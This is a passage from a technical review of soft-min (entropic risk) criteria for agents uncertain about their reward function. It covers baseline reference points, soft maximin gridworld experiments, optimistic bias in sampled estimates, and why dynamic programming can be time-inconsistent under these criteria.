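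Subtracting a baseline policy's return removes the offset while keeping the scale of the rewards. Brown and colleagues subtracted the demonstrator's return under each hypothesis from the policy's return. Any constant that a hypothesis adds to the reward appears in both returns and cancels if the runs are equally long. For linear rewards, the calculation takes little compute. Javed and colleagues show that an agent can average the features in the demonstrations once and multiply the result by each sampled weight vector. If the policy meets a feature exactly as often as the demonstrator did, uncertainty about that feature's weight has no effect on the comparison.

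The baseline then becomes a default that other policies have to beat under uncertainty. With B as the baseline, A is worth +5 under r_1 and −1 under r_2, whatever the offset of r_2. At α = 0.5, A's soft-min is +0.29, so the agent switches to A. At α = 1 it is −0.31, so the agent keeps B. If A is the baseline instead, the agent keeps A at α = 1. The choice of baseline therefore determines which policy the agent follows at that α, which is reasonable if the demonstrator is competent but harder to defend otherwise. Subtracting a baseline also does not remove differences in scale.

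Inverse reward design needs a reference point for the same reason. Adding a constant to the true reward raises the training score of every proxy equally, so the posterior cannot determine the constant. Suppose one hypothesis gives a robot 1 per step on either dirt or lava, and another gives 11 on dirt and 6 on lava. The minimum is 1 for both surfaces, so a maximin agent has no reason to avoid the lava. If the reference point is typical behaviour in training, here driving on dirt, the values become 0 and −5 for lava and 0 under both hypotheses for dirt, so the agent prefers dirt. This choice assumes that behaviour in training was about equally acceptable under every hypothesis.

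Another possible reference point is staying where the robot starts. Doing nothing then scores 0 under every hypothesis, and a very cautious agent may never move, because almost any action looks bad under some hypothesis. *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2022) describes such paralysis in agents with many objectives. It suggests that the agent ask a person for help when it rejects, out of caution, an action it would have chosen by simply summing the objectives, and it has no other usable plan.

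Fixing both scale and offset takes two reference points. For example, the designer could set one outcome to 0 and a known mild harm to −1 under every hypothesis. Smith and colleagues mention earlier work that used the penalty of some mild action as a unit. Their own proposal, which they did not test, keeps the existing zero and rescales each objective so that its average distance from zero is 1. Two reference points preserve differences in stakes better than range normalisation does, but only if the designer can find two outcomes that each really have the same value under every hypothesis.

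### Experiments with soft maximin functions

Smith and colleagues tested how several formulas for combining objectives respond to rescaled rewards. Their objectives are separate values that an agent should balance, not guesses at one true reward, so the results are more relevant to the soft-min formula itself than to its use under uncertainty.

Their function ELA sums 1 − exp(−X_i) over the objectives, where X_i is the agent's estimate of an action's value for objective i. Since taking a logarithm preserves order, ELA ranks actions exactly as a soft-min with equal probabilities and α = 1 would. An older function, MORE, omits the 1 and gives the same ranking. Smith and colleagues confirmed in a supplementary test that the two behave identically. They worked mostly on a variant called SFELLA, which uses the same exponential for negative values and log(X_i + 1) for positive ones, so that large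 gains still matter.

They compared these functions with a plain sum and with a threshold rule, which first brings the safety objective up to a set level and then maximises the other. In four small gridworlds, the agent has a primary objective, such as delivering bottles quickly, and an impact objective, such as not leaving bottles on the floor. A separate performance score, which the agent does not receive, adds penalties for lasting damage. The table gives this score averaged over 5,000 learning episodes, with 100 repetitions.

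| Environment | ELA | SFELLA | Plain sum | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 4.1 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 16.4 | 28.0 | 28.8 | 27.1 |
| Doors | −9.3 | 4.4 | −0.5 | 3.9 |
| Sokoban (pushing a box) | 5.3 | −10.3 | −15.0 | 10.8 |

ELA, the function that matches the soft-min, beat the plain sum in two environments and lost to it in the other two. A mismatch of scale may explain part of this. In Doors, every sensible route to the goal earns more than 40. The exponential of −40 is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, which is so small that adding it to 1 in double precision gives exactly 1. An agent with α = 1 then cannot tell a fast route from a slow one. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they designed SFELLA for values between about −3 and 3, and that values in these environments vary much more widely.

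They then multiplied either the primary or the impact reward by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100 without adjusting the formulas. They changed only one objective at a time, so the experiment doesn't test rescaling both together. They published this comparison for SFELLA but not for ELA or MORE, and the results were mixed. With a rescaled primary reward, SFELLA did significantly better than the threshold rule during learning in 10 of 16 cases and worse in five. With a rescaled impact reward, it did better in six of 16 according to the marks in their table (five according to the text) and worse in two. In the abstract they present this as improved robustness to scale, but in the discussion they call it contrary to their prediction that SFELLA would gain most from rescaling.

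The scores after learning show more clearly how much the choice of units can matter. In Sokoban, multiplying the impact reward by 10 raised SFELLA's score from 4.4 to 40, the best score any method reached, and so did dividing the primary reward by 100. The threshold rule scored 40 with the original rewards and at every scale of the primary reward, but fell to −4 when the impact reward was divided by 10 or 100, because its threshold stayed the same.

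Another of their functions failed because it assumed that the impact objective is never positive. It squares this objective and subtracts the result. But the environments rewarded changes in impact, so undoing damage produced a positive number, and the function penalised the repair as heavily as damage of the same size. It scored slightly below the plain sum in all four environments.

The only rescaling test of a function equivalent to the soft-min used a different environment, where an agent collects food, drink and gold. Supplies of food and drink run down, but gold does not. Smith and colleagues raised the reward for a step on the gold tile from 0.1 to 1.6 in four doublings. With MORE, the time spent on gold rose until the reward was between 0.2 and 0.4, then fell. At 1.6, the MORE agent spent 40 of the last 5,000 steps on gold, compared with 258 for SFELLA.

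A rough calculation reproduces the peak. Let g be the gold reward per step and n the number of steps the agent has spent on gold. At α = 1, another step on gold adds about g·exp(−gn) to the score. If food and drink are near zero, the step also lowers the score by about 0.018 + 0.09 = 0.108, the amounts that the gold tile drains from them. The agent stops when the gain equals the loss, at n = log(g/0.108)/g. This n is largest when g is 0.108 times e, or about 0.29. When g is below 0.108, gold is not worth collecting, and with the original reward of 0.1 both agents almost never visited the gold tile.

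If one hypothesis assigns positive reward to gold, increasing the reward it assigns to each piece can make a soft-min agent spend less time collecting gold. Losing interest in gold after collecting plenty can be sensible for an agent that balances separate needs, but it is harder to justify when the objectives are guesses at one true reward.

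## Estimating the soft-min from a limited number of samples

The calculations for the doubtful region used exact probabilities for five hypotheses that Javed and colleagues had written down. An agent that infers its rewards rarely has such a list. For TrashBot, Javed and colleagues used 20 sampled reward functions, and the soft-min over those 20 only estimates the soft-min over the posterior.

### Why the estimate is too optimistic

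The obvious method is the plug-in estimator, which treats K draws from the posterior as if they were the whole posterior:

Ŝ = −(1/α) log [ (1/K) Σ exp(−α v_k) ].

The average in the brackets is an unbiased estimate of Σ p_i exp(−α v_i). But −log is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the expected value of −log of the average is at least −log of its expected value. Dividing by α gives E[Ŝ] ≥ S, and the inequality is strict unless every hypothesis gives the policy the same value. Sadana, Delage and Georghiou (2024), in *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization*, prove the same result for financial losses, where the estimator underestimates risk on average.

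Suppose the robot uses 20 independent draws to estimate the soft-min of crossing at α = 0.01, whose true value is −210. The estimate depends almost entirely on how often the robot draws r_1, the hypothesis worth −500.

| Draws of r_1 | Probability | Typical estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.8% | +28 |
| 1 | 37.7% | −210 |
| 2 | 18.9% | −274 |
| 3 or more | 7.5% | −313 or lower |

The estimates average about −145, so the bias is +65. When r_1 is missing, the robot crosses, although it would go round if it applied the same criterion to the full posterior.

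Variance contributes more to the error than bias does. *Prior-predictive value from fast-growth simulations* (2014), which studies the same log of an averaged exponential, splits the mean square error into variance plus squared bias. Here the root mean square error is about 148, and subtracting the average bias from every estimate would lower it only to 133.

Large errors in the cautious direction are rarer. By Markov's inequality, an average of positive numbers exceeds k times its expected value with probability at most 1/k. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) uses this to bound the error of a log-average on one side. For the soft-min, Ŝ therefore falls short of S by log(k)/α or more with probability at most 1/k. No similar bound limits how often Ŝ is far too high.

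### How many draws are enough

Write Y for exp(−αv). Expanding the logarithm around the expected value of Y gives the leading term of the bias:

E[Ŝ] − S ≈ Var(Y) / (2αK · E[Y]²).

*Planning under Noise with Neural Operators* (Chen, Nam and colleagues, 2026) derives this term for a robot planner that takes the log of a simulated average. For crossing, the term is 39 at K = 20, well short of the actual bias of 65, but the approximation improves with more draws. The bias is about 4 at K = 200 and 0.4 at K = 2,000. For returns between 0 and 1, *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) proves that the bias and variance shrink in proportion to 1/K, with constants that grow rapidly as risk aversion increases.

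For Gaussian returns with standard deviation σ, Var(Y)/E[Y]² is exp(α²σ²) − 1, which depends only on ασ. The largest contributions to the average of Y come from returns about ασ standard deviations below the mean. *Free-energy estimates from nonequilibrium trajectories under varying-temperature protocols* (2023) concludes that the number of draws needed grows as exp(α²σ²/2). Ignoring constants, that is about 7 draws at ασ = 2, 3,000 at ασ = 4 and 270,000 at ασ = 5.

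Physicists face the same problem when they estimate a system's free energy from repeated measurements of work, because the formula is the same. Jarzynski's *Rare events and the convergence of exponentially averaged work values* distinguishes the typical runs an experimenter ordinarily sees from the dominant runs that contribute most to the average. In his example, a piston moves out of a box of gas much faster than the particles travel. In a typical run, almost no particle hits the piston, so the measured work is close to zero. In the dominant runs, half the particles happen to start at enormous speed towards the piston. An experimenter could repeat the measurement many times, get almost the same answer each time, and still get the free energy wrong. Two samples of 20 reward functions that both lack r_1 will likewise agree on an estimate of about +28.

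The designer can't reliably detect the problem by checking the weights either. If r_1 appears once among 20 draws, it gets about 91% of the tilted weight, so the designer can see that the estimate depends mostly on one draw, but if r_1 is missing from the sample, the weights are fairly even and the estimate looks sound.

For a single bad hypothesis with probability p, about 3/p independent draws give a 95% chance of including it at least once. For r_1, this takes 59 draws. Successive steps of a Markov chain are correlated, so a chain needs more steps. Thinning the chain makes the remaining draws less correlated but discards information. For linear rewards, thinning saves little computation, because scoring the same runs under one more weight vector takes almost none. Keeping thousands of draws for the soft-min would therefore take far less computation than running the policy thousands of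 times.

### The Gaussian shortcut

Adding samples takes more compute when each one is a large neural reward model. For ensembles of three to ten such models, Hahami and colleagues recommend replacing the plug-in estimator with the sample mean minus α/2 times the sample variance, the first two terms of the cumulant expansion. They argue that the plug-in estimator is biased and too sensitive to a single low score, and that a small ensemble gives poor estimates of the higher terms. Even the sample variance has a relative error of √(2/(K − 1)), which is about 71% for K = 5.

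If the scores are Gaussian, the shortcut is an unbiased estimate of the soft-min, because the sample mean and sample variance are both unbiased. The 71% relative error also assumes Gaussian scores. The value of crossing has a distribution with one distant outlier, so the relative error of its sample variance at K = 5 is higher, about 179%.

When the distribution is not Gaussian, the shortcut is an unbiased estimate of something other than the soft-min. For crossing, that value was −65 at α = 0.01, which is too high, and −697 at α = 0.1, which is too low. Once α exceeds about 0.072, it falls below −500, the lowest return under any hypothesis. The plug-in estimate can't fall below −500 because it always lies between the lowest and highest returns in the sample.

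The shortcut also does not protect against a missing hypothesis. Without r_1, the remaining values have mean 31.6 and variance 645, so at α = 0.01 the shortcut gives +28, the same as the plug-in estimator. The shortcut is most useful when α times the spread is small and the designer has some reason to expect a roughly Gaussian posterior.

### Heavy tails

More draws help only if the soft-min is finite. Suppose the probability of a return below −x is exp(−x/100). The soft-min is then finite only for α below 0.01, because at 0.01 or above exp(−αv) grows at least as fast as the tail probability shrinks. For α between 0.005 and 0.01, the soft-min is finite but Var(Y) is not, so the formula for the leading bias does not apply. Sadana and colleagues avoid this range by assuming that the tail probability shrinks faster than exp(−2αx).

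At α = 0.02 the true soft-min is minus infinity, and the plug-in estimate keeps falling, by about 115 on average with every tenfold increase in K. CVaR over the worst 10% is −330 in this example, and its sample estimate converges. Hahami and colleagues recommend CVaR or other quantile-based criteria when the tail is this heavy.

CVaR also has estimation problems. According to *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, its estimate is unbiased if the cutoff is fixed at the true optimum, and its variance rises as the tail fraction shrinks. In practice, an agent picks the cutoff that gives the highest result on the same sample, which makes the estimate optimistic. The sample must also include the bad hypothesis, and 20 draws miss r_1 as often for CVaR as for the soft-min.

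### Corrections for the bias

The simplest correction estimates the leading term of the bias from the sample and subtracts it. For bounded values, Chen and colleagues find that this leaves a bias of order 1/K² instead of 1/K. But the sample variance is large only if the sample contains the rare low returns. When r_1 is missing from the sample, the correction lowers the estimate of +28 by about 0.2. The correction cannot exceed 1/(2α), or 50 here, because the variance of K positive numbers is less than K times the square of their average.

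Sadana and colleagues compared a correction of this form, but twice as large, with several others on three investment projects. In each of 1,000 trials, they drew 10,000 losses from a known mixture of five Gaussians and estimated the risk at α = 3. For the two riskier projects, most of the existing methods substantially underestimated the risk. The ordinary bootstrap failed because it resamples the data, so it never produces an extreme loss that isn't already there. The median-of-means method splits the sample into blocks and takes the median of their results. It works badly here because most blocks contain no extreme loss, and those that do have little effect on the median.

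Leave-one-out estimation is different, because its bias is in the cautious direction. It rests on another way of writing the soft-min:

S = max over t of E[ t + 1/α − (1/α) exp(−α(v − t)) ].

For each draw, the method chooses t from the other draws and then evaluates the bracket on the draw it left out. Since a t chosen this way is rarely the best one for the true distribution, the estimate is too low on average. In the experiment of Sadana and colleagues, the estimate was still too optimistic in over 75% of repetitions, but a few extremely pessimistic results pulled the average down. The robot's estimates would follow the same pattern. If r_1 appears once among 20 otherwise typical draws, the leave-one-out estimate is about −1,090, and if r_1 does not appear, it is close to +28.

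Their own method fits a smooth distribution to the sample, then draws many new samples of the same size from it. The fitted distribution has a known entropic risk, so they can measure how far the plug-in estimate typically misses and add the median error to the original estimate. Fitting by maximum likelihood, the standard choice, still underestimated the bias. They therefore tried two other fits:

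- The first splits the data into groups and adjusts the distribution until simulated groups show the same spread of entropic risks as the real ones. This greatly reduced the bias, but it takes a lot of computation.
- A cheaper fit concentrates on the largest loss in each group. It overestimated the risk.

Both fits extrapolate from the losses in the sample to more extreme ones, which makes sense if the tail is smooth. A posterior over reward functions may not have a smooth tail. For example, you couldn't predict from returns of −40, 0, 40 and 50 that a fifth hypothesis would give a return of −500. Insurers also have a fixed record of past losses, whereas an agent with a posterior can usually draw more reward functions, which addresses the shortage of samples more directly than fitting a tail.

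An exactly unbiased estimate is possible if the number of draws may vary. *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2020) shows how to estimate the log of a probability without bias by repeating a trial until it succeeds. The idea carries over to the soft-min if the designer knows a number m below which no return can fall. The agent draws a reward function and stops with probability exp(−α(v − m)), otherwise it draws again. If it rejects J draws before it stops, the estimate is

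m + (1/α)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/J),

or just m if J is zero. To see why this is unbiased, let s be the overall chance of stopping at each draw, which equals exp(−α(S − m)). The term 1/k appears only if the first k draws all fail to stop the process, which has probability (1 − s)^k. The sum of (1 − s)^k/k over all k is −log s, or α(S − m), so the expected value of the estimate is S.

For crossing, with m = −500 and α = 0.01, the procedure takes 18 draws on average and stops at r_1 91% of the time. It rarely misses r_1 because it keeps drawing until it finds one nearly as bad. A single estimate still has a standard deviation of about 120, so the agent must average many. The number of draws rises steeply if m is too low. In TrashBot, the only guaranteed lower bound on a 100-step return is −100, and at α = 1 a policy with a soft-min near zero would need about e^100 draws.

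### Noisy returns and the choice among policies

The agent also has to estimate each v_i from a limited number of runs, and the errors in these estimates have the opposite effect on average. The soft-min is concave in the v_i, so by Jensen's inequality, unbiased noise in the estimates lowers the expected soft-min. To leading order, the reduction is α/2 times the expected variance of the errors across hypotheses, with each hypothesis weighted by its tilted posterior probability.

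Javed and colleagues use 4,000 steps per update by default, enough for 40 runs of 100 steps, and score every reward function on the same runs. An error that is the same for every hypothesis, such as an unlucky detour that all of them penalise equally, shifts the soft-min without biasing it. Only errors that differ between hypotheses bias it, and these are large when the policy seldom visits a disputed region. A robot that crosses on 5% of its runs has a true soft-min of +0.06 at α = 0.01. If it estimates the five returns from 20 runs, using the correct probabilities, the estimated soft-min averages −0.16. The two biases have opposite signs, but a designer can't rely on them to cancel, because one depends on the number of runs and the other on the number of reward functions.

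Choosing the policy with the highest estimate adds more optimism. Suppose the robot can cross any one of ten regions, each with its own independent version of the same five hypotheses. With 20 joint draws, there is a 99% chance that at least one region's −500 never appears. The robot picks such a region because its estimate is highest. Scoring the chosen policy on fresh draws removes this selection effect but not the bias of the plug-in formula. Sadana and colleagues simulated an insurer that tuned its degree of caution on held-out data, and found that correcting the held-out scores for this bias led to higher, more accurate premiums and lower risk on new data.

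### Reward functions with no probability

With enough draws, an agent will eventually find any reward function that has positive posterior probability, but neither more draws nor a different α will give weight to one whose posterior probability is zero.

For a related reason, Sadana and colleagues replace the usual KL-limited adversary with one that can move each sampled point by up to a distance ε. For rewards that are linear in a list of features, v_i is the dot product of the weight vector w_i and f, the expected number of times the policy meets each feature. The worst such move lowers every v_i by ε times the length of f, and so lowers the soft-min by the same amount. Driving over lava adds to the length of f, so it increases this penalty even if no sampled reward function penalises lava.

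This changes the criterion rather than improving the estimate of the soft-min. It also penalises features that the posterior is sure about, such as picking up trash, and the designer still has to choose ε. Most importantly, the adversary can only change the weights of features on the list. If lava is not on the list, no value of α or ε gives the robot an incentive to avoid it.

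## Planning with the soft-min over a posterior of rewards

When it is known how the environment responds to actions, a planner can calculate a policy in advance instead of learning by trial and error. The usual method is dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last decision and stores one value for every state. For the soft-min, dynamic programming can return a policy that scores far below the best one, but another exact method exists. Before choosing a method, the designer also has to decide which returns go into the exponentials.

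### Whole policies, single outcomes or single steps

In the soft-min, each v_i is the expected return of a whole policy. An engineer could instead apply the formula to the returns of each possible run and then average the results. Suppose there are two equally likely reward hypotheses, α is 2, and the agent's outcome depends on a fair coin flip. On heads, it receives an outcome worth 4 under r_1 and 0 under r_2, written (4, 0). On tails, it chooses between (1, 1) and (0, 3). The agent never observes its rewards, so it cannot learn which hypothesis is true.

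If the agent plans to take (0, 3) on tails, its expected returns are 2 and 1.5, and the soft-min is

−(1/2) log((exp(−4) + exp(−3))/2) ≈ 1.69.

If it plans to take (1, 1), they are 2.5 and 0.5, and the soft-min is only 0.84. The outcome (0, 3) looks risky in isolation, but it does well under exactly the hypothesis that makes heads worthless. Applying the soft-min elsewhere reverses the preference:

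| Where the formula applies | Plan with (0, 3) | Plan with (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-policy values | 1.69 | 0.84 |
| Each outcome, followed by an average over the coin | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Hypotheses and coin together | 0.35 | 0.57 |

The scores fall from the top row to the bottom, or stay level, in every such problem. Let ω be one way a run can go, P(ω) its probability under the policy, and g_i(ω) its return under r_i. Since the environment is known and the rewards are unobserved, P(ω) is the same under every hypothesis, and v_i = Σ P(ω) g_i(ω). The list of the v_i is therefore an average of the lists for single outcomes. The soft-min is concave, so

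S(v) ≥ Σ P(ω) S(g(ω)).

Aggregating outcome by outcome is thus at least as pessimistic as aggregating whole-policy values. The two agree when chance changes the return by the same amount under every hypothesis, as with a slip that delays the robot by five seconds whatever the true reward is. Applying one soft-min to hypotheses and chance together gives −(1/α) log Σ P(ω) exp(−α S(g(ω))), which is the soft-min over outcomes of each outcome's soft-min over hypotheses. A soft-min never exceeds the average, so this score is never higher than the other two.

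Researchers who study agents with several objectives distinguish the scalarised expected return, which averages a policy's returns over runs and then combines the objectives, from the expected scalarised return, which combines the objectives in each run and then averages. The two can differ because applying a nonlinear formula before averaging can give a different result from applying it afterwards, as *AETDICE* (2026) points out. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example in which one policy averages 1.5 per step on each of two objectives and another averages 1, yet any single episode of the first policy has a combined score of zero. According to *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021), the scalarised expected return suits a user who benefits from many executions of a policy, and the expected scalarised return suits a user who gets only one.

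The same test helps with reward uncertainty. Over many runs, the robot's average return approaches v_i for whichever r_i is true, so heads and tails compensate for each other. On a single run, the robot gets either (4, 0) or the outcome it chose on tails, so neither can compensate for the other. The case for whole-policy values is therefore strongest for an agent that repeats its task.

A designer could also apply the soft-min to the reward at each step and add the results. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) considers this appropriate when an immediate combination of rewards matters in itself, for example when it is dangerous. When the rewards are uncertain, the step-by-step score can be too high or too low. At α = 0.0005, ten crossings of the doubtful region would score +12 step by step, although their whole-policy soft-min is −712. A score of +12 would be right if the crossings were of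 ten different regions with independent uncertainty. For the robot with two jobs, each worth 1 under only one of two equally likely hypotheses, doing both is worth 1 for certain, but the step-by-step score at α = 2 is only 0.57.

Scoring each step separately amounts to assuming that the true reward function changes at random from one step to the next. This makes dynamic programming easy, but the criterion no longer describes an agent that is uncertain about a fixed reward function.

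### A concave program over occupancies

For whole-policy values, the planner can optimise over occupancies, as in the linear program of BROIL. Write d(s, a) for the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. The expected return under r_i is the inner product of d and r_i, a standard identity that *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses. The planning problem is then to maximise

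−(1/α) log Σ p_i exp(−α Σ d(s, a) r_i(s, a))

over all non-negative d that satisfy, for every state s′,

Σ_a d(s′, a) = ν(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a) d(s, a).

Here ν(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, γ is the discount factor, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to s′. The constraint equates the discounted visits to a state with the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere. (Some authors multiply d by 1 − γ, which makes the occupancies sum to one.)

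The constraints are linear, and the objective is a concave function of expressions that are linear in d, so any local maximum is global and a convex solver can find it. The problem has one variable for each state-action pair. Each extra hypothesis adds a term to the sum but no new variables.

The solver returns occupancies, from which the planner recovers a policy by setting π(a | s) = d(s, a)/Σ_b d(s, b) in every state the agent visits. This policy is stationary, meaning that its action probabilities depend only on the current state. No policy with memory can do better. Any policy, however long its memory, has occupancies that satisfy the constraints. Suppose the agent follows the stationary policy recovered from them. Its state visits x(s) satisfy

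x(s′) = ν(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} x(s) π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a),

and so do the visits of the original policy. For γ below 1 these equations have exactly one solution, so the two policies have the same occupancies and the same expected return under every hypothesis. Nothing in this argument depends on the soft-min, and it holds equally for CVaR and the hard minimum. The recovered policy may have to randomise, since the soft-min can prefer mixtures.

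The argument requires that the agent cannot observe its rewards while it acts. Suppose the robot with two jobs has two rounds and α is still 2. Without feedback, the best plan is to do each job once, for a soft-min of 1. With feedback, the robot can try job A, repeat it if it gives a reward and otherwise switch to job B. Its total reward is then 2 under one hypothesis and 1 under the other, which gives a soft-min of 1.28. The robot's behaviour now depends on which hypothesis is true, so a single set of occupancies can't describe it, and the robot needs memory.

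When a general solver is too slow, the planner can maximise the soft-min by solving a series of ordinary planning problems. Starting from any policy, it computes the tilted posterior q and finds the best policy for the single reward function Σ q_i r_i. It then moves the current occupancies part of the way towards those of the new policy, and repeats. This is the Frank–Wolfe, or conditional gradient, method of convex optimisation. Because the soft-min is concave in the occupancies, it can rise in total by at most the difference in expected return between the new policy and the current one under Σ q_i r_i. The planner has to average the occupancies rather than the action probabilities, because averaging action probabilities generally does not average the expected returns.

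### Why ordinary dynamic programming fails

In the coin example, a backward planner begins with the choice on tails. There (1, 1) has a soft-min of 1 and (0, 3) has a soft-min of 0.35, so the planner selects (1, 1). It has then settled on a plan that scores 0.84 from the start, half of the 1.69 available. (If the planner may randomise on tails, it takes (0, 3) about 12% of the time, and the plan still scores only 0.95.)

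The choice on tails depends on what the agent would have received on heads. If heads were worth (0, 4) instead of (4, 0), the best initial plan would be to take (1, 1) on tails, with a soft-min of 0.84 against 0.35 for the alternative, even though the options on tails and the agent's beliefs are unchanged. A single stored value for tails cannot lead to both decisions, because it contains no information about heads. A planner could postpone the choice by storing the values of every useful continuation under every hypothesis, but the number of continuations to store can multiply with every decision.

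Backward planning can fail even when the other branch is worth nothing. Suppose the agent reaches the same choice with probability 0.1 and otherwise receives 0 under both hypotheses. It plans to take (0, 3), because that plan has expected returns of 0 and 0.3 and a soft-min of 0.128, while a plan to take (1, 1) has a soft-min of 0.1. But if it recalculates on arrival, it prefers (1, 1), which has a soft-min of 1, to (0, 3), which has a soft-min of 0.35. The preference changes because the soft-min depends on the scale of the returns. The 0.1 probability divides the returns by ten, which has the same effect on the ranking as dividing α by ten. An agent that recalculates on arrival with the original α is therefore ten times as risk-averse as it was when it made the plan. Discounting has a similar effect on decisions far in the future.

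In both cases the agent is time-inconsistent, because it makes a plan and later abandons it without having learned anything about the rewards. The simplest remedy is to compute the whole policy once and follow it. The agent can also keep using the tilted posterior it computed at the start. For the best plan in the original coin example, that posterior puts 27% on r_1 and 73% on r_2. Under these weights (0, 3) is worth 2.19 and (1, 1) is worth 1, so the agent keeps to its plan. An agent that recalculates the weights after tails gets only half the soft-min it could have.

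Whether recalculation is a mistake depends again on how often the agent acts. A designer who deploys a robot for thousands of runs, and judges it by the soft-min of its average performance, should not let it recalculate. In a single run, once the coin lands tails, the agent can no longer get the benefit from heads, so the cautious choice of (1, 1) is easier to defend.

### The claim that entropic risk is time-consistent

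Several papers describe the entropic risk measure as the only criterion that avoids this problem. Hau and colleagues say it is the only dynamically consistent measure among the convex risk measures that depend solely on the distribution of outcomes. Marthe and colleagues say it is the only such measure that dynamic programming can optimise efficiently. Russel and colleagues give time-consistency as a reason for choosing it.

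These claims rest on the tower property. If an agent applies the soft-min to everything it is uncertain about and will learn some fact Y before the end, it can calculate the soft-min for each possible value of Y and then take the soft-min of the results. This gives the same answer as doing everything at once. In the coin example, the joint criterion gives heads a value of 0.35 and tails, with (1, 1), a value of 1. The soft-min of these two numbers is 0.57, as in the table. The agent prefers (1, 1) at the start and still prefers it on arrival, so its preferences are consistent.

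The whole-policy soft-min is a different criterion. It averages over the coin toss first, then applies the entropic formula to the hypotheses. But the agent learns the result of the toss first and may never learn which hypothesis is true. Recalculating after the toss reverses the order of the average and the soft-min, which can change the result. The tower property holds for each operation separately but not for the combination.

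Russel and colleagues use this combination, with a plain average over chance inside the entropic formula. Their usual constraint is a soft-min of at least 1 at α = 0.9. In the coin example, an agent that maximises the mean under this constraint would plan to take (0, 3), because that plan has the higher mean and comfortably satisfies the constraint. If the coin then lands tails, always taking (0, 3) has a soft-min of 0.70, which violates the constraint, so the agent would have to change its plan.

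They also credit time-consistency with making their policy independent of history, but this would hold under any risk measure, because their algorithm searches only among policies that depend on the current state. When only the reward is uncertain, such policies are sufficient because they can achieve the same state-action occupancies as policies with memory. When transitions are uncertain, the agent's history is evidence about the true model, so a policy with memory may do better.

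Planning with a joint criterion is not simple either when the true reward function is fixed but unknown, because the agent has to remember what it has already earned under each hypothesis. It can keep a weight for each hypothesis i, starting at p_i and multiplying it by exp(−α γ^t r_i(s, a)) after the action at step t. Dynamic programming works if the state includes these weights, but with N hypotheses they can add as many as N continuous variables.

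A recursive version avoids the extra variables by applying the soft-min at every step. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*, study this version when transitions are random and rewards are known. The value of a state is its immediate reward plus γ times the soft-min of the next state's value. Some stationary, deterministic policy is optimal. They prove that an agent learning from recorded data may need a number of samples that grows exponentially in α/(1 − γ). Marthe and colleagues consider recursive risk measures hard to interpret and usually poor approximations to the same measure applied to the total return.

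### Soft-robust planning methods

Most experiments on cautious planning concern uncertain transitions, not rewards. Their authors often call these methods soft-robust because they weigh several models by probability and do not plan for the worst one alone. The methods apply the entropic formula in different places:

| Source | What is uncertain | Where the formula applies | How it finds a policy |
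|---|---|---|---|
| Eriksson and Dimitrakakis | Transitions and rewards | Whole-policy values | Approximate dynamic programming or gradients |
| Bäuerle and Rieder | Transitions and unobserved costs | Whole-policy values | Ordinary planning with a pessimistic prior |
| Russel and colleagues | Transitions | Whole-policy values, as a constraint | Gradients |
| Hau and colleagues | Transitions, redrawn at every step | Models and chance together | Dynamic programming with a changing α |

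Eriksson and Dimitrakakis define their objective over whole policies, but their dynamic program solves a different problem. It keeps a separate value for each sampled environment and works backwards through the states. In each state it picks the action with the highest average exponential utility across the environments, then updates every environment's value to match that action. Because it applies the utility separately in each state, it selects (1, 1) in the coin example. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis call the algorithm approximate and use it in their gridworld, where the agents learned both transitions and rewards from experience. Over about 100 runs, risk-seeking agents lost more return relative to the best risk-neutral policy than the other agents did. The risk-averse and risk-neutral agents behaved almost identically, but this is weak evidence of how the exact soft-min policy would have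 behaved, since the algorithm does not maximise the stated objective.

Their gradient method optimises whole-policy values directly and must estimate the expected return in each sampled environment before taking the exponential. If it used a single simulated run per environment, the exponential would also penalise randomness within the run, and the agent would be optimising the joint criterion. In the option-pricing task, where they modelled rewards and transitions with Gaussian processes, a CVaR version was overly cautious, like the mildest soft-min setting. Sampling environments also took a lot of computation. The Bayesian agents trained on hundreds of thousands of episodes, compared with millions for the reference policy, so some of the differences may be due to the amount of training.

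Bäuerle and Rieder avoid the inconsistency by solving for the adversary's weights at the start. Translated from costs to rewards, they look for the q that minimises

V*(q) + (1/α) KL(q‖p),

where V*(q) is the highest expected return of any policy when q is the agent's prior. For a fixed q, computing V*(q) is an ordinary Bayesian planning problem, which dynamic programming can solve. In the coin example, with q_1 as the weight on r_1, V*(q) is 1.5 + 0.5·q_1 as long as q_1 is below 2/3. Adding the penalty and minimising gives q_1 = 0.27 and a value of 1.69, as before.

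If the transitions are uncertain too, the agent learns about them as it acts, so the state must include its current belief. The agent updates this belief by Bayes' rule, starting from the pessimistic prior q rather than p, which keeps its later decisions consistent with the plan. When only the rewards are uncertain and the agent never observes them, the belief stays constant and can be left out of the state.

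There are no experiments beyond the worked example of the statistician. Caution raises her initial probability from 0.1 to 13/30, at which point she makes one observation but never a second. Under CVaR over the worst fraction δ, the adversary can raise that initial probability to 0.1/δ, so the observation becomes worthwhile when δ falls to about 23%.

Russel and colleagues turn their constraint into a penalty, and the algorithm adjusts the penalty's size, λ, during training. To match the constraint, each sampled model's gradient should be weighted by the model's probability times 1 + αλ exp(−α v_i), which resembles the mixture of mean and entropic weights in PG-BROIL. Their printed formula has a minus sign in place of the plus, which would give bad models less weight. The cautious behaviour they report suggests that the error is in the paper and not in their code.

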